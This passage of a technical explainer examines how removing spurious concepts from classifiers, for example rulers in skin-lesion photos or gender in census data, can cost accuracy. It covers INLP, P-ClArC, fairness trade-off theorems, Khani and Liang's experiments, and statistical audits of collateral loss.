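Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on text classifiers trained on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to rely on it. They therefore knew that a removal method that worked as intended would leave the classifiers' accuracy unchanged.

In the first of four tasks, a model judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Two tasks used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. In the last task, which was synthetic, the model had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept was sentence length. For each task, the researchers ran INLP on several versions of the data. The concept label agreed with the task label from 50% of the time, meaning no correlation, to nearly always.

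In every version of the synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On the contradiction task, INLP reduced the model to guessing in every version except the one without correlation. On both tweet tasks, accuracy ended below 60% in every version with a correlation.

Stopping removal before accuracy falls, as Ravfogel and colleagues suggested, can leave a classifier more dependent on the concept than it was before. When the labels in the synthetic data agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds of removal. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the model's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

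The toy classifier behaves in the same way. Suppose its head scores only the border. After one projection removes the direction (0.6, 0.8), the score becomes 0.64 × border − 0.48 × ruler. The melanoma at (2, 0) now scores 1.28, and the classifier still detects it. The same melanoma with a ruler scores 0.32, and the classifier misses it. A test on photographs without rulers would show no loss, even though the projection has made the score depend on rulers.

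These results also undermine amnesic probing, which deletes a concept with INLP and treats a fall in accuracy as proof that the model had been using that concept. In these experiments, accuracy fell in models that had not been using the deleted concept.

Training a network against a probe, as Learning Not to Learn does, has a related weakness. Kumar and colleagues prove that a network can keep some of the concept while the probe does no better than it would on a network that had discarded the concept. Keeping the concept can also give a larger margin on the main task, and training then favours keeping it. In their experiments, adversarial training reduced but did not end the reliance on negation words, and made no significant difference on the other three tasks. A classifier that had ignored the concept began to use it after adversarial training.

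The proofs cover linear probes on a frozen representation. The experiments drop several of the theory's assumptions, but they involve only text and mostly one language model, RoBERTa. Kumar and colleagues conjecture, but have not shown, that every removal method based on a probe will fail in similar ways.

An earlier experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues fits the pattern, though in that case the concept could help the model do its task. They trained a network to judge whether tweets were happy or sad and used INLP to remove information about the author's race. When race and mood were unrelated in the data, accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When Black authors had written 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

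Part of that 17-point drop is intended, because the uncorrected network could use the writer's dialect as a clue to the mood. But 67% is also 9 points below what the network achieved when dialect gave no clue, and those 9 points look like collateral loss. The split is rough, because a network trained on the skewed tweets may have learned less about mood even before the correction. The loss occurred even though Ravfogel and colleagues had trained each round's detector on tweets of a single mood, a precaution much like Delzer and Bender's advice to take both sets of images from one class.

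Repeated projection does not always do visible harm. After 35 rounds on the word vectors, the correlation between word-pair similarities and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Still, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

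### Directions that the network shares

The damage described so far comes from poor estimates of the direction. Bareeva and colleagues tested whether P-ClArC's second assumption holds when the estimate is good. They made pairs of images that differed only in an added artifact, computed the direction from those pairs, and measured how much clean images varied along it.

An experiment on skin photographs treated bright reflections as the artifact. Photographs without reflections still varied considerably along the reflection direction, and those with pale skin or white patches had especially high values. The network apparently encodes several kinds of white spots similarly. P-ClArC would suppress them all, including some that may matter for the diagnosis.

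A second test used computer-generated images of two classes of birds. The researchers added a green box to a third of the class 0 training images and relabelled those images as class 1, so that the network would learn to answer "class 1" whenever it detected a box. Class 1 birds without the box then also had high values along the green-box direction, probably because a late layer represents images partly by the answer they lead to, and the box and the class 1 birds led to the same answer. Deleting the box direction therefore moved these birds towards class 0.

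Matched pairs are also imperfect, because the added box sometimes covers the bird's beak, so the two images differ in beak as well. Averaging over many pairs reduces this error but cannot remove an overlap that training created. In another dataset, with ten classes of birds, the artifacts appeared only with class 0. In one network, the direction for one of these artifacts had a cosine of 0.90 with the average direction of class 2, so the two nearly coincided.

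### A shortcut for one class can be evidence for another

Deleting a direction can remove legitimate signal even if the direction represents exactly one concept, when the network distinguishes more than two classes. In Bareeva and colleagues' example of the horse detector, stripes are a shortcut for the class "horse" because hurdles have them, but they are also the main evidence for the class "zebra".

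The head computes every class score from the same activations. P-ClArC edits those activations before they reach the head, so it cannot remove stripes from the horse score alone. Suppose a zebra's body contributes 3 points to "horse" and 2.5 to "zebra", while its stripes add 1 point to "horse" and 2 to "zebra". The totals are 4 and 4.5, and the network correctly predicts "zebra". Without the stripes, the totals are 3 and 2.5, and the prediction becomes "horse". A more accurate direction would not prevent this error, because the correction removed only the stripes' contribution and left the body's intact.

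The same conflict could arise in a chest X-ray network that reports both collapsed lungs and badly placed tubes. The network should not use a drain as evidence of a collapsed lung, but it needs to detect the drain to check its placement. Which concepts are valid depends on everything the network reports, and an engineer who corrects one diagnosis at a time could easily overlook this.

Bareeva and colleagues respond by applying the correction only under certain conditions, for example when the network's first prediction is "horse". The network can then still use stripes in images it has already classified as zebras. But they acknowledge that the correction can still damage valid concepts in the images it is applied to. In the skin example, a rule that corrected only photographs with rulers would leave the score of the melanoma at (2, 0) unchanged, but the score of the one at (2, 2) would still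 drop from 4 points to 0.08.

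## Must accuracy fall even when the removal is perfect?

Some of the damage from projection comes from a badly estimated concept direction, which a better tool could avoid. But accuracy could fall even with a perfect tool, one that removed every trace of the ruler and changed nothing more than it had to. How far it must fall depends on whether the corrected model's diagnoses are still allowed to correlate with rulers.

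### When diagnoses must be independent of the ruler

The strictest requirement is that the classifier report melanoma equally often for lesions with and without rulers. Fairness researchers, for whom the concept is usually gender or race, call this demographic parity. Perfect erasure guarantees demographic parity because a head can't compute anything correlated with the ruler from activations that contain no information about it.

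Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this requirement sets a lower limit on error. The error rate among lesions with rulers plus the error rate among lesions without them must be at least the difference between the two groups' base rates, here the share of lesions in each group that are malignant.

The proof is short. Let b₁ and b₀ be the base rates with and without rulers, e₁ and e₀ the error rates, and p the share of lesions that the classifier reports as melanoma, which must be the same in both groups. If 40% of a group is malignant and the classifier reports only 25%, it must miss melanomas amounting to at least 15% of the group. If it reports too many, the excess consists of false alarms. So e₁ ≥ |b₁ − p| and e₀ ≥ |p − b₀|, and adding the two gives

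e₁ + e₀ ≥ |b₁ − p| + |p − b₀| ≥ |b₁ − b₀|

The last step holds because going from b₁ to b₀ by way of p cannot be shorter than going directly.

Suppose a clinic has 2,000 photographs of lesions. Rulers appear in 400 of them, and 40% of these lesions are malignant, against 10% of the other 1,600. That makes 160 melanomas in each group. The two error rates must sum to at least 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, but the classifier can divide the errors between the groups in different ways. These are the fewest errors possible for three values of p:

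| Share reported as melanoma | Missed melanomas with rulers | False alarms without rulers | Sum of error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 of 160 | 0 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 25% | 60 of 160 | 240 | 0.30 | 15% |
| 40% | 0 | 480 | 0.30 | 24% |

The lowest possible overall error is 6%. The group without rulers is four times as large as the group with rulers, so a classifier that minimises overall error makes no mistakes on the larger group. It misses three quarters of the melanomas photographed with rulers, which may well be the lesions that worried the doctors most.

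Without the requirement, a classifier that recognised every melanoma from the lesion alone would make no errors. It would report melanoma in 40% of the lesions with rulers and 10% of the others, which are the actual rates of the disease. The 120 melanomas missed under the requirement are therefore collateral loss.

A classifier also can't reach the 6% minimum by ignoring rulers. Suppose it flags a share q of melanomas and a share r of moles as melanoma, whether or not a ruler is present. It then flags 0.4q + 0.6r of the lesions with rulers and 0.1q + 0.9r of those without. These are equal only if q = r, in which case it flags moles as often as melanomas and is useless. A useful classifier can meet the requirement only if it, or the erasure step before it, treats lesions with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether a ruler is present.

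Accuracy has to fall less if independence is only partial. Zhao and Gordon show that if the reporting rates may differ by d, the error rates must sum to at least the base-rate difference minus d. In the clinic, allowing a difference of 10 percentage points lowers the minimum overall error from 6% to 4%, or 80 missed melanomas.

They also trained networks on records from the 1994 US Census to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, with gender as the concept to remove. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 0.197. The correction was adversarial, like Learning Not to Learn, and they varied its strength:

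| Correction | Difference in reporting rates | Sum of error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 15.7% |
| Strength 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 16.6% |
| Strength 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 20.1% |

At strength 5, the predictions were already almost independent of gender, and the sum of the error rates had risen by only 0.020. Raising the strength to 50 barely reduced the remaining difference but added another 0.065 to the sum, so most of the loss at that strength was avoidable. The theorem did not require either increase, because the minimum was about 0.17 in both cases and the uncorrected network was already well above it. The theorem is more likely to require an increase when a classifier is accurate, because it has fewer errors to begin with.

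### Requirements that a perfect classifier can meet

An engineer can instead require independence within each label, which the literature calls equalized odds. The classifier must then catch the same share of melanomas with and without rulers, and raise false alarms on the same share of moles. A perfect classifier catches all the melanomas and raises no false alarms in either group, so it meets this requirement whatever the base rates are. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that requiring equal error rates in the two groups does not rule out a perfect classifier either.

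An imperfect classifier may still lose accuracy under these requirements. If it caught some melanomas only because of the ruler, it will now miss them, but this loss is intended.

Rebalancing the data also removes the conflict. The clinic has 240 benign lesions with rulers and 1,440 without. If each benign lesion without a ruler is given a weight of one sixth, both groups have weighted totals of 160 malignant and 240 benign lesions. The base rates are then equal, so the theorem's lower bound is zero, and a perfect classifier's diagnoses are independent of rulers in the weighted data.

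The classifier's predictions are still correlated with rulers among the clinic's actual patients, because rebalancing did not change which patients have melanoma. An engineer who tested there whether the predictions were independent of rulers would find a difference of 30 percentage points and might try to correct it. This correction would cause the loss of accuracy that rebalancing had avoided.

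### How much information can survive perfect erasure?

The same conflict appears if we measure information instead of errors. The mutual information between two quantities, measured in bits, is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. In the example clinic, the diagnosis gives about 0.065 bits of information about whether a ruler is present, out of 0.72 bits in total. Activations that identify every melanoma must therefore keep at least 0.065 bits of information about the ruler, because a diagnosis read from them also helps predict whether a ruler is present.

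*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) describes the ideal representation as one that keeps all information about the label and none about the concept. This is generally unattainable when the label and the concept are correlated, but compromises are possible. Choosing at random between any two representations for each image can give any trade-off on the line between them, depending on how often each is chosen.

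*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* asks how much information about the original activations can survive, whatever task they will serve. The 2025 paper proves that after perfect erasure the new activations Z can retain at most

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the mutual information between Z and the original activations X. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know the concept A. The paper assumes that X has finitely many possible values, each of which occurs either only with the concept or only without it. The limit is then the total information in X minus the information in the concept.

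The smallest example has four equally likely kinds of photograph, showing a melanoma or a mole, with or without a ruler. Telling all four apart takes two bits, one for the diagnosis and one for the ruler. Erasure can remove the ruler bit and keep the full diagnosis by giving both kinds of melanoma photograph code 1 and both kinds of mole photograph code 2.

But erasure could also give code 1 to melanomas with rulers and moles without them, and code 2 to the rest. Half the photographs with each code have rulers and half are melanomas, so the codes contain no information about either the ruler or the diagnosis. They still retain one bit about the original activations, the most that the theorem allows. A method can therefore reach the limit and be useless to the hospital, unless the engineer also specifies which information to keep.

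Erasure can reach the limit when the groups have the same probabilities, even in a different order, as in this example. In the 2,000-lesion clinic the probabilities differ, because 40% of lesions with rulers are melanomas, compared with 10% of those without. If one code stands for melanoma and the other for benign, each code must be equally common in both groups. To lower the melanoma code to 10% among lesions with rulers, erasure has to give three quarters of the melanomas in that group the benign code. These are the 120 missed melanomas from the first table.

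In synthetic tests, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* found that earlier methods either left the concept detectable or lost much of the other information. The paper's method reached the limit when the groups' distributions matched. It also removed information about religion from numerical representations of online comments, with little loss of accuracy in predicting toxicity. The method requires the distribution of the activations, which is hard to estimate from a small dataset.

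### A deletion that leaves all the evidence in place

The accuracy losses discussed so far came from requiring independence. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found a loss that occurs without that requirement. In their setting, the legitimate features determine the answer exactly, so the artifact adds no information, and deleting it leaves those features intact. A Stanford AI Lab post about the work attributes the loss to a lack of training data.

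Their simplest example has one training photograph. To apply it to skin lesions, suppose the model predicts a risk score whose true value is 2 × border + 2 × diameter. A third input, the ruler's prominence, equals border + α × diameter for some number α. All values are relative to the average lesion. The training photograph has border 1 and diameter 0, so its ruler value is 1 and its risk is 2.

Many sets of weights fit this photograph. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in simple linear models. Without the ruler, the model must put a weight of 2 on the border, for a sum of 4. With the ruler, it can put a weight of 1 on each, for a sum of 2, so it uses the ruler even though it doesn't need to.

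The photograph contains no evidence about diameter, so neither model gives it any weight directly. But the ruler value depends on diameter, and the model with the ruler predicts

border + (border + α × diameter) = 2 × border + α × diameter

It has acquired a weight of α on diameter through the ruler, while the model without the ruler has a weight of 0. The correct weight is 2, so deleting the ruler increases the error if α is between 0 and 4. For a new lesion with border 1 and diameter 1, the true risk is 4:

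| α | Prediction with ruler | Prediction without ruler | Effect of deleting the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | Error rises from 0.5 to 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | Error falls from 3 to 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | Error falls from 3 to 2 |

The loss in the first row is intended loss under the definitions used so far, because the model tracked diameter only through the ruler. If the next clinic used rulers differently, the model's predictions would be wrong. But the loss is avoidable, since a second training photograph with a different diameter would have let the model learn the correct weight directly.

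### Which patients lose accuracy?

Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 extends this to any number of features and training examples, as long as there are fewer examples than features. Some combinations of features vary in the training data, and the paper calls these the seen directions. Both models predict perfectly along them, so all the errors come from unseen directions, such as diameter in the example.

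The weight on the ruler depends on how well the ruler and the true answer agree in the seen directions. The model uses the same weight in the unseen directions, whether or not the agreement continues there. Deleting the ruler increases the error if two conditions hold. First, the ruler and the answer must agree in both sets of directions or disagree in both, so that the ruler moves predictions the right way. Second, the weight must be less than twice the best weight for the unseen directions, because a larger weight overshoots so far that ignoring the ruler would be better.

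The unseen directions that matter are those in which the test patients vary, so the same deletion can help one group and harm another. In a version with three features, the correct weights are 2, 2 and 2, and the only training example has a non-zero value for the first. With the artifact, the model's effective weights are 2, 2 and −2. Without it, they are 2, 0 and 0. Deleting the artifact harms patients who differ mainly in the second feature and helps those who differ mainly in the third. (The text of the paper reverses the two groups, but the weights it gives lead to this result.)

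If someone can alter the artifact independently of everything else, however, Khani and Liang prove that a model that uses the artifact has a higher worst-case error than one that doesn't. A hospital that expects rulers to change may therefore be right to remove the ruler, even if doing so lowers accuracy on its current patients.

### Why balanced data give no guarantee

Balancing the data makes the base rates equal and removes the conflict that Zhao and Gordon described, but deleting the artifact can still reduce accuracy. Khani and Liang prove that for almost any list of artifact values and correct answers, even a perfectly balanced one, someone could choose the legitimate features so that deleting the artifact increases the error on one test set and reduces it on another with the same artifact values and answers.

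A model's reliance on an artifact also depends on the legitimate features in each example. For instance, if the artifact is a ruler, a training set might contain four photographs, one for each combination of high or low risk with ruler or no ruler, coded as +1 and −1. The legitimate features in each photograph are unrelated to those in the others. If these features were equally strong in all four, the weight on the ruler would be zero. But if they are half as strong in the high-risk photograph with a ruler, perhaps because it is faint, and the feature vectors of the other three have length 1, the paper's formula gives the ruler a weight of 0.375.

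A model needs large weights to fit a faint photograph through its legitimate features, so using the ruler reduces the required weights more for faint photographs than for clear ones. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that a correlation confined to the hardest examples was enough to tilt a probe's concept direction in a balanced sample.

Khani and Liang show that even when the artifact and the answer depend on entirely different features, the training and test data can make deleting the artifact harmful. The relationship between artifact and answer settles the matter in advance only when the artifact is always a fixed multiple of the answer, in which case deleting it never reduces the error.

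### Lipstick, digits and toxic comments

The theory covers linear regression without noise, so Khani and Liang also tested small neural networks. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and trained a network on 1,000 labelled examples to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. As well as the photograph, the network received a separate yes-or-no entry for earrings, which served as the artifact. They compared networks with and without this entry, averaging over 50 runs:

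| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings entry | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

The overall drop in accuracy is one percentage point because much larger changes partly cancel out. In a test set of 10,000 people, the two groups that fit the correlation would have about 350 more errors and the other two about 250 fewer, a net increase of about 100.

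Setting the earrings entry to the worse value for each person reduced the first network's accuracy to 66.7%, so it relied heavily on that entry. The second network never received the entry, but it could still have used the earrings visible in the photographs. The experiment therefore shows the effect of deleting an input while leaving all the other evidence in place, which is what the theory describes. It doesn't show what would happen if the network ignored earrings completely.

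In another dataset, Double-MNIST, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the network must identify the left one. The two digits match 90% of the time. The network also received the right digit's label as a separate input, and deleting that label reduced overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% when the digits matched, and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% when they didn't.

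These networks also had only 1,000 labelled examples. The difference between the networks with and without the label shrank as Khani and Liang added more. This supports their explanation, since more varied examples leave fewer unseen directions. It also suggests the loss should be largest where labelled examples are scarce, as they often are for rare diseases.

The last dataset consisted of Wikipedia comments that people had rated as toxic or not. The artifacts were 17 identity terms, including "gay", "black" and "Chinese", and Khani and Liang replaced each with a neutral marker. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among toxic comments, the largest difference in accuracy between any two identity terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points. Among non-toxic comments, it fell from 20.5 to 1.8.

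Accuracy changed most on comments containing the word "gay", rising by 19 points on non-toxic ones and falling by 40 points on toxic ones. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the same sentence can insult one group and be harmless to another, and the marker hides which group is meant, which a moderator would need to know. Some of the labels were also biased. For example, raters had marked the comment "username is gay" as toxic, so a model that correctly classified it as non-toxic would lose accuracy.

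### Recovering accuracy with unlabelled data

If the loss comes from a lack of training data, photographs without a diagnosis might help, and they are much cheaper to collect than diagnosed ones. Khani and Liang use unlabelled examples in a method called robust self-training. The original model, which receives the artifact as input, predicts labels for these examples. A new model that doesn't receive the artifact then trains on the labelled examples and these predictions.

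In the regression example, suppose an unlabelled photograph has border 0 and diameter 1. Its ruler value is α, so the original model predicts a risk of α. The new model must fit both this prediction and the original training photograph, and it learns weights of 2 on border and α on diameter. It makes the same predictions as the original model without using the ruler. Khani and Liang prove that this works in general in their linear setting, given enough varied unlabelled examples.

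The method recovered some of the lost accuracy in all three experiments:

| Dataset | With artifact | Artifact deleted | Deleted, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| CelebA | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Toxic comments | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

According to the theory, the self-trained model should match the original in every group, but on CelebA it didn't. Its accuracy on people with only earrings was 58.7%, close to the 59.1% after simple deletion and far above the original 33.3%. On people with both lipstick and earrings, accuracy rose only from 84.1% after deletion to 85.2%, compared with 95.0% originally. Most of the improvement came from the largest group, people with neither.

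This result was better than the theory guarantees, because self-training can also copy the original model's mistakes. If α is −1 in the regression example, the new model learns the harmful weight of −1 on diameter, and deleting the ruler no longer reduces the error. The unlabelled photographs should come from a place where rulers accompany the same kinds of lesion as in the training data. Otherwise the new model will learn from the original model's wrong predictions.

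### When another shortcut takes over

A model that loses its main shortcut may rely more on another one. Khani and Liang illustrate this with two artifacts and one training example, which could be a photograph with both a ruler and an ink mark. The lesion's border, the ruler and the ink all have the value 1, and the correct answer is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on each. Without the ink, the border and the ruler must produce the same answer, so each weight rises to 1, which increases the model's reliance on the ruler by half.

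The effect on errors depends on the patient. In this example, the ruler value also falls by 3 for each unit of a second feature, and the ink value falls by 3 for each unit of a third. The correct weight on each feature is 2.

| | Weight on ruler | Effective weight on second feature | Effective weight on third feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler and ink | 2/3 | −2 | −2 |
| Ruler only | 1 | −3 | 0 |
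| Correct | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Deleting the ink moves the third feature's weight closer to its correct value but moves the second's further away. Patients who differ mainly in the second feature were already getting poor predictions because of the ruler, and the deletion makes those predictions worse.

Deleting one artifact can increase the model's reliance on another when both push predictions the same way in the training data, because each can partly substitute for the other. If they push in opposite directions, the model may have used one to offset the other, so deleting one can reduce its reliance on the other.

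In a CelebA test, Khani and Liang gave the network entries for both hair colour and earrings, then deleted the one for hair colour. Overall accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.5%. With the earrings entry set to whichever value hurt accuracy most, accuracy was 68.5% before the deletion and 66.7% after it, so the network had become somewhat more dependent on earrings. For people wearing earrings but no lipstick, accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. These changes are small, but they are in the direction the theory predicts.

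In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in larger vision models and in methods designed to correct shortcuts. They built a dataset called UrbanCars, in which the model must tell city cars from country cars such as trucks. Each picture also has a background and a second object, for example an alley and a fire hydrant, or a forest road and a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The matches are independent, so both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of the pictures.

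Researchers often judge a correction by the model's accuracy on the worst group, which here would usually be that 0.25%. This can't show which cue the model is using, so Li and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are. Many corrections reduced the model's reliance on one cue but increased it on the other. An engineer who tested only for the removed cue would have missed the increase. Greater reliance on the other cue could also have hidden a loss of accuracy by making up for it.

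Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When they added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

A version of the network trained on pictures with altered textures, to make it rely less on texture, gained 52 points on cartons. By that measure, this training had strengthened the watermark shortcut. But the watermark reduced this network's overall accuracy by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the standard one, which suggests it had become less sensitive to the watermark. The comparison is harder to interpret because this network was also less accurate without the watermark, at 60.1%.

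*MiMu* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which a model trained with both background and watermark shortcuts relied less on the background than one trained with the background shortcut alone. We would expect this if the first model split its reliance between the two shortcuts, but the paper compared separately trained models and did not remove a shortcut from either. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists measuring how shortcuts affect one another in language models as a problem for future research.

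Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a model on pictures in which the engineer has altered each known shortcut. They report that it reduces the model's reliance on several shortcuts at once without increasing its reliance on the others. The engineer must know in advance which kinds of shortcut are present.

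## How can one measure what a correction destroyed besides the artifact?

The simplest check needs a test set in which every photograph has two labels, one for the diagnosis and one for whether a ruler is present. Together, the labels divide the photographs into four groups. Take the clinic with 2,000 photographs again, and suppose its classifier has learned to treat a ruler as a sign of melanoma. An engineer corrects the classifier and counts the correct diagnoses in each group before and after. These counts are illustrative and don't come from an experiment:

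| Group | Photographs | Expected change | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with ruler | 160 | Fall | 150 (93.8%) | 125 (78.1%) |
| Benign with ruler | 240 | Rise | 120 (50.0%) | 190 (79.2%) |
| Melanoma without ruler | 160 | Rise or none | 110 (68.8%) | 96 (60.0%) |
| Benign without ruler | 1,440 | Fall or none | 1,400 (97.2%) | 1,390 (96.5%) |
| All | 2,000 | | 1,780 (89.0%) | 1,801 (90.05%) |

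The expected changes can be predicted from how the classifier used the shortcut. If a ruler no longer adds to the melanoma score, every photograph with a ruler gets a lower score, so the classifier catches fewer melanomas in those photographs and raises fewer false alarms. If the classifier also treated the absence of a ruler as a sign that a lesion is benign, the correction raises the scores of photographs without one, so it catches more melanomas there but raises more false alarms. Otherwise, results for photographs without a ruler should not change. Khani and Liang's lipstick classifier showed both kinds of change, as accuracy fell in the two groups that fit the correlation and rose in the other two.

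If accuracy falls on benign lesions with rulers or on melanomas without them, that goes against the expected pattern and suggests that the correction also damaged legitimate signal. Here the classifier catches 14 fewer melanomas without rulers. This loss doesn't show in overall accuracy because the classifier gets 70 more benign lesions with rulers right, which outweighs the losses in the other three groups.

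The expected falls can include collateral loss as well as the intended loss, and one can't tell them apart from the counts alone. The signs also depend on the direction of the shortcut. All four are reversed for a network that treats ink as evidence of a harmless mole, as one trained on ISIC 2019 might.

Accuracy within a group can be misleading if there are more than two diagnoses. In one of their skin experiments, Bareeva and colleagues found that P-ClArC reduced accuracy on clean photographs from 83.3% to 61.0%, but the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 79.4% to 21.5%. This could happen if the corrected network gave nearly every lesion the most common diagnosis.

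### Could the fall be due to chance?

The engineer tested the classifier on the same 160 clean melanomas before and after the correction, which allows a lesion-by-lesion comparison. Suppose the corrected classifier misses 20 melanomas that it used to detect and detects 6 that it used to miss. The other 134 results didn't change, so they don't show whether the correction did more harm than good.

McNemar's test uses only the 26 changes. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, describes it as a way to compare two classifiers on one dataset. If the correction were as likely to gain a melanoma as to lose one, the number of gains would follow the same distribution as the number of heads in 26 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6, in either direction, is

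p = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,6)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.009

where C(26,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 26 changes. So chance is an unlikely explanation.

*The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* suggests this exact calculation for fewer than about 20 changes and an approximation for larger numbers. The approximation gives 0.011 here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too cautious and favour the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and so lowers p to about 0.006. The choice makes little difference here, but it could with fewer changes. An engineer who tests both suspicious groups has two chances of a false alarm and should allow for that, for instance by doubling p.

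The test assumes that the results are independent, but results from five photographs of one patient's back are not. It also accounts only for chance variation in which patients are in the test set. If the correction involved retraining, some answers would have changed anyway, because training starts from random weights. Retraining the uncorrected classifier several times shows how much the number of clean melanomas it detects varies from run to run.

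Small groups make the test weak. With 40 clean melanomas, 5 losses and 1 gain would lower sensitivity by 10 percentage points, but p would be 0.22. With fewer than six changes, the exact two-sided test can't give a p below 0.05, even if every change is a loss.

A high p-value therefore doesn't show that a correction is harmless. A safer approach is to set the largest acceptable loss before the test and require evidence that the real loss is smaller. Suppose the hospital accepts a loss of 5 percentage points on clean melanomas. The observed loss is 8.75 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15, so the correction fails. With 40 melanomas and the 10-point loss, the interval would run from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 22, and the correction would fail again, this time for lack of evidence.

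Showing that a correction is harmless takes more patients than most test sets have. If the correction changes 16% of the results, as here, but gains as many melanomas as it loses, the clinic needs about 510 clean melanomas for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss, but it has 160.

The hospital has to set the tolerance in advance because an engineer who has already seen a loss of 8.75 points can easily find reasons to accept 9. The hospital can also set a stricter tolerance for missed melanomas than for false alarms, whereas overall accuracy counts both errors equally.

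### Thresholds and rankings

A correction can make a classifier miss more melanomas just by lowering its scores, much as ink raised them in Winkler's experiment. If the lesions still rank in the same order, lowering the threshold undoes the damage.

The counts for clean photographs help distinguish such a shift from a loss of information. The correction reduced the melanomas caught from 110 to 96 and increased the false alarms from 40 to 50. The ten extra false alarms could be chance, but a simple shift in the scores, like a change in threshold, should have moved both counts in the same direction. To get back to 40 false alarms, the engineer would have to raise the threshold, and the classifier would then catch at most 96 melanomas. The corrected classifier therefore seems to have become worse at ranking clean lesions.

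In the photographs with rulers, by contrast, the number of melanomas caught fell from 150 to 125 and the number of false alarms fell from 120 to 50. Subtracting the same number of points from the score of every photograph with a ruler would have this effect, so these counts are not evidence that the ranking within the group changed.

An engineer with the scores can check the ranking by computing the AUC separately for photographs with and without rulers. A single AUC for the whole test set is harder to interpret because it also compares melanomas with rulers to benign lesions without them. The ruler helps the model separate these pairs, so a perfect correction could lower the overall AUC while leaving the ranking within each group intact.

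The AUC shows whether a new threshold could repair the loss, while the counts at the current threshold show what would happen to patients if nobody changed it. Both are worth reporting. The engineer should choose any new threshold on photographs outside the test set, because one tuned to the test photographs will look better than it is.

### When a group is empty

This audit is impossible if one of the four groups is empty, as when no X-rays show a chest drain without a collapsed lung. An average over the remaining groups would hide the gap, so the missing result should be reported as unknown.

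Researchers can fill the gap by adding the artifact to existing images. Erogullari and colleagues tested a hair-colour classifier on two versions of a set of celebrity portraits, one without artificial artifacts and one with a timestamp in every picture. A fall in accuracy on the clean version measures collateral loss, while poor accuracy on the stamped version shows that the classifier still relies on the timestamp. Bareeva and colleagues made a similar test set by adding a bright reflection to every skin photograph.

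Adding a ruler to the clean photographs would also help show why the corrected classifier still raises false alarms on 21% of benign lesions with rulers, compared with 3.5% of those without. Either it still responds to rulers, or the lesions that doctors measured look more dangerous. The clinic's counts fit both explanations. If the diagnoses don't change when the engineer adds the ruler, the second is more likely.

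But a benign lesion with an added ruler is not the same as one that worried a doctor enough to measure it. An artificial group can differ from the missing one in ways unrelated to the artifact, and language research shows how large the effect can be. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and tend to answer "yes" when the sentences share most of their words.

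Joshi and colleagues measured this with two sets of sentence pairs that shared many words and for which the right answer was "no". The first set came from the same collection as the training data, and the model RoBERTa-large got 93.6% of it right. Other researchers wrote the second set, HANS, to expose the shortcut, and RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of it right. An older model, BERT-base, scored 82.5% on the first set and 12.9% on HANS. HANS also contains passive sentences and words like "probably" in constructions that are rare in the training data, so the low scores may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

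### Testing each medical concept with two probes

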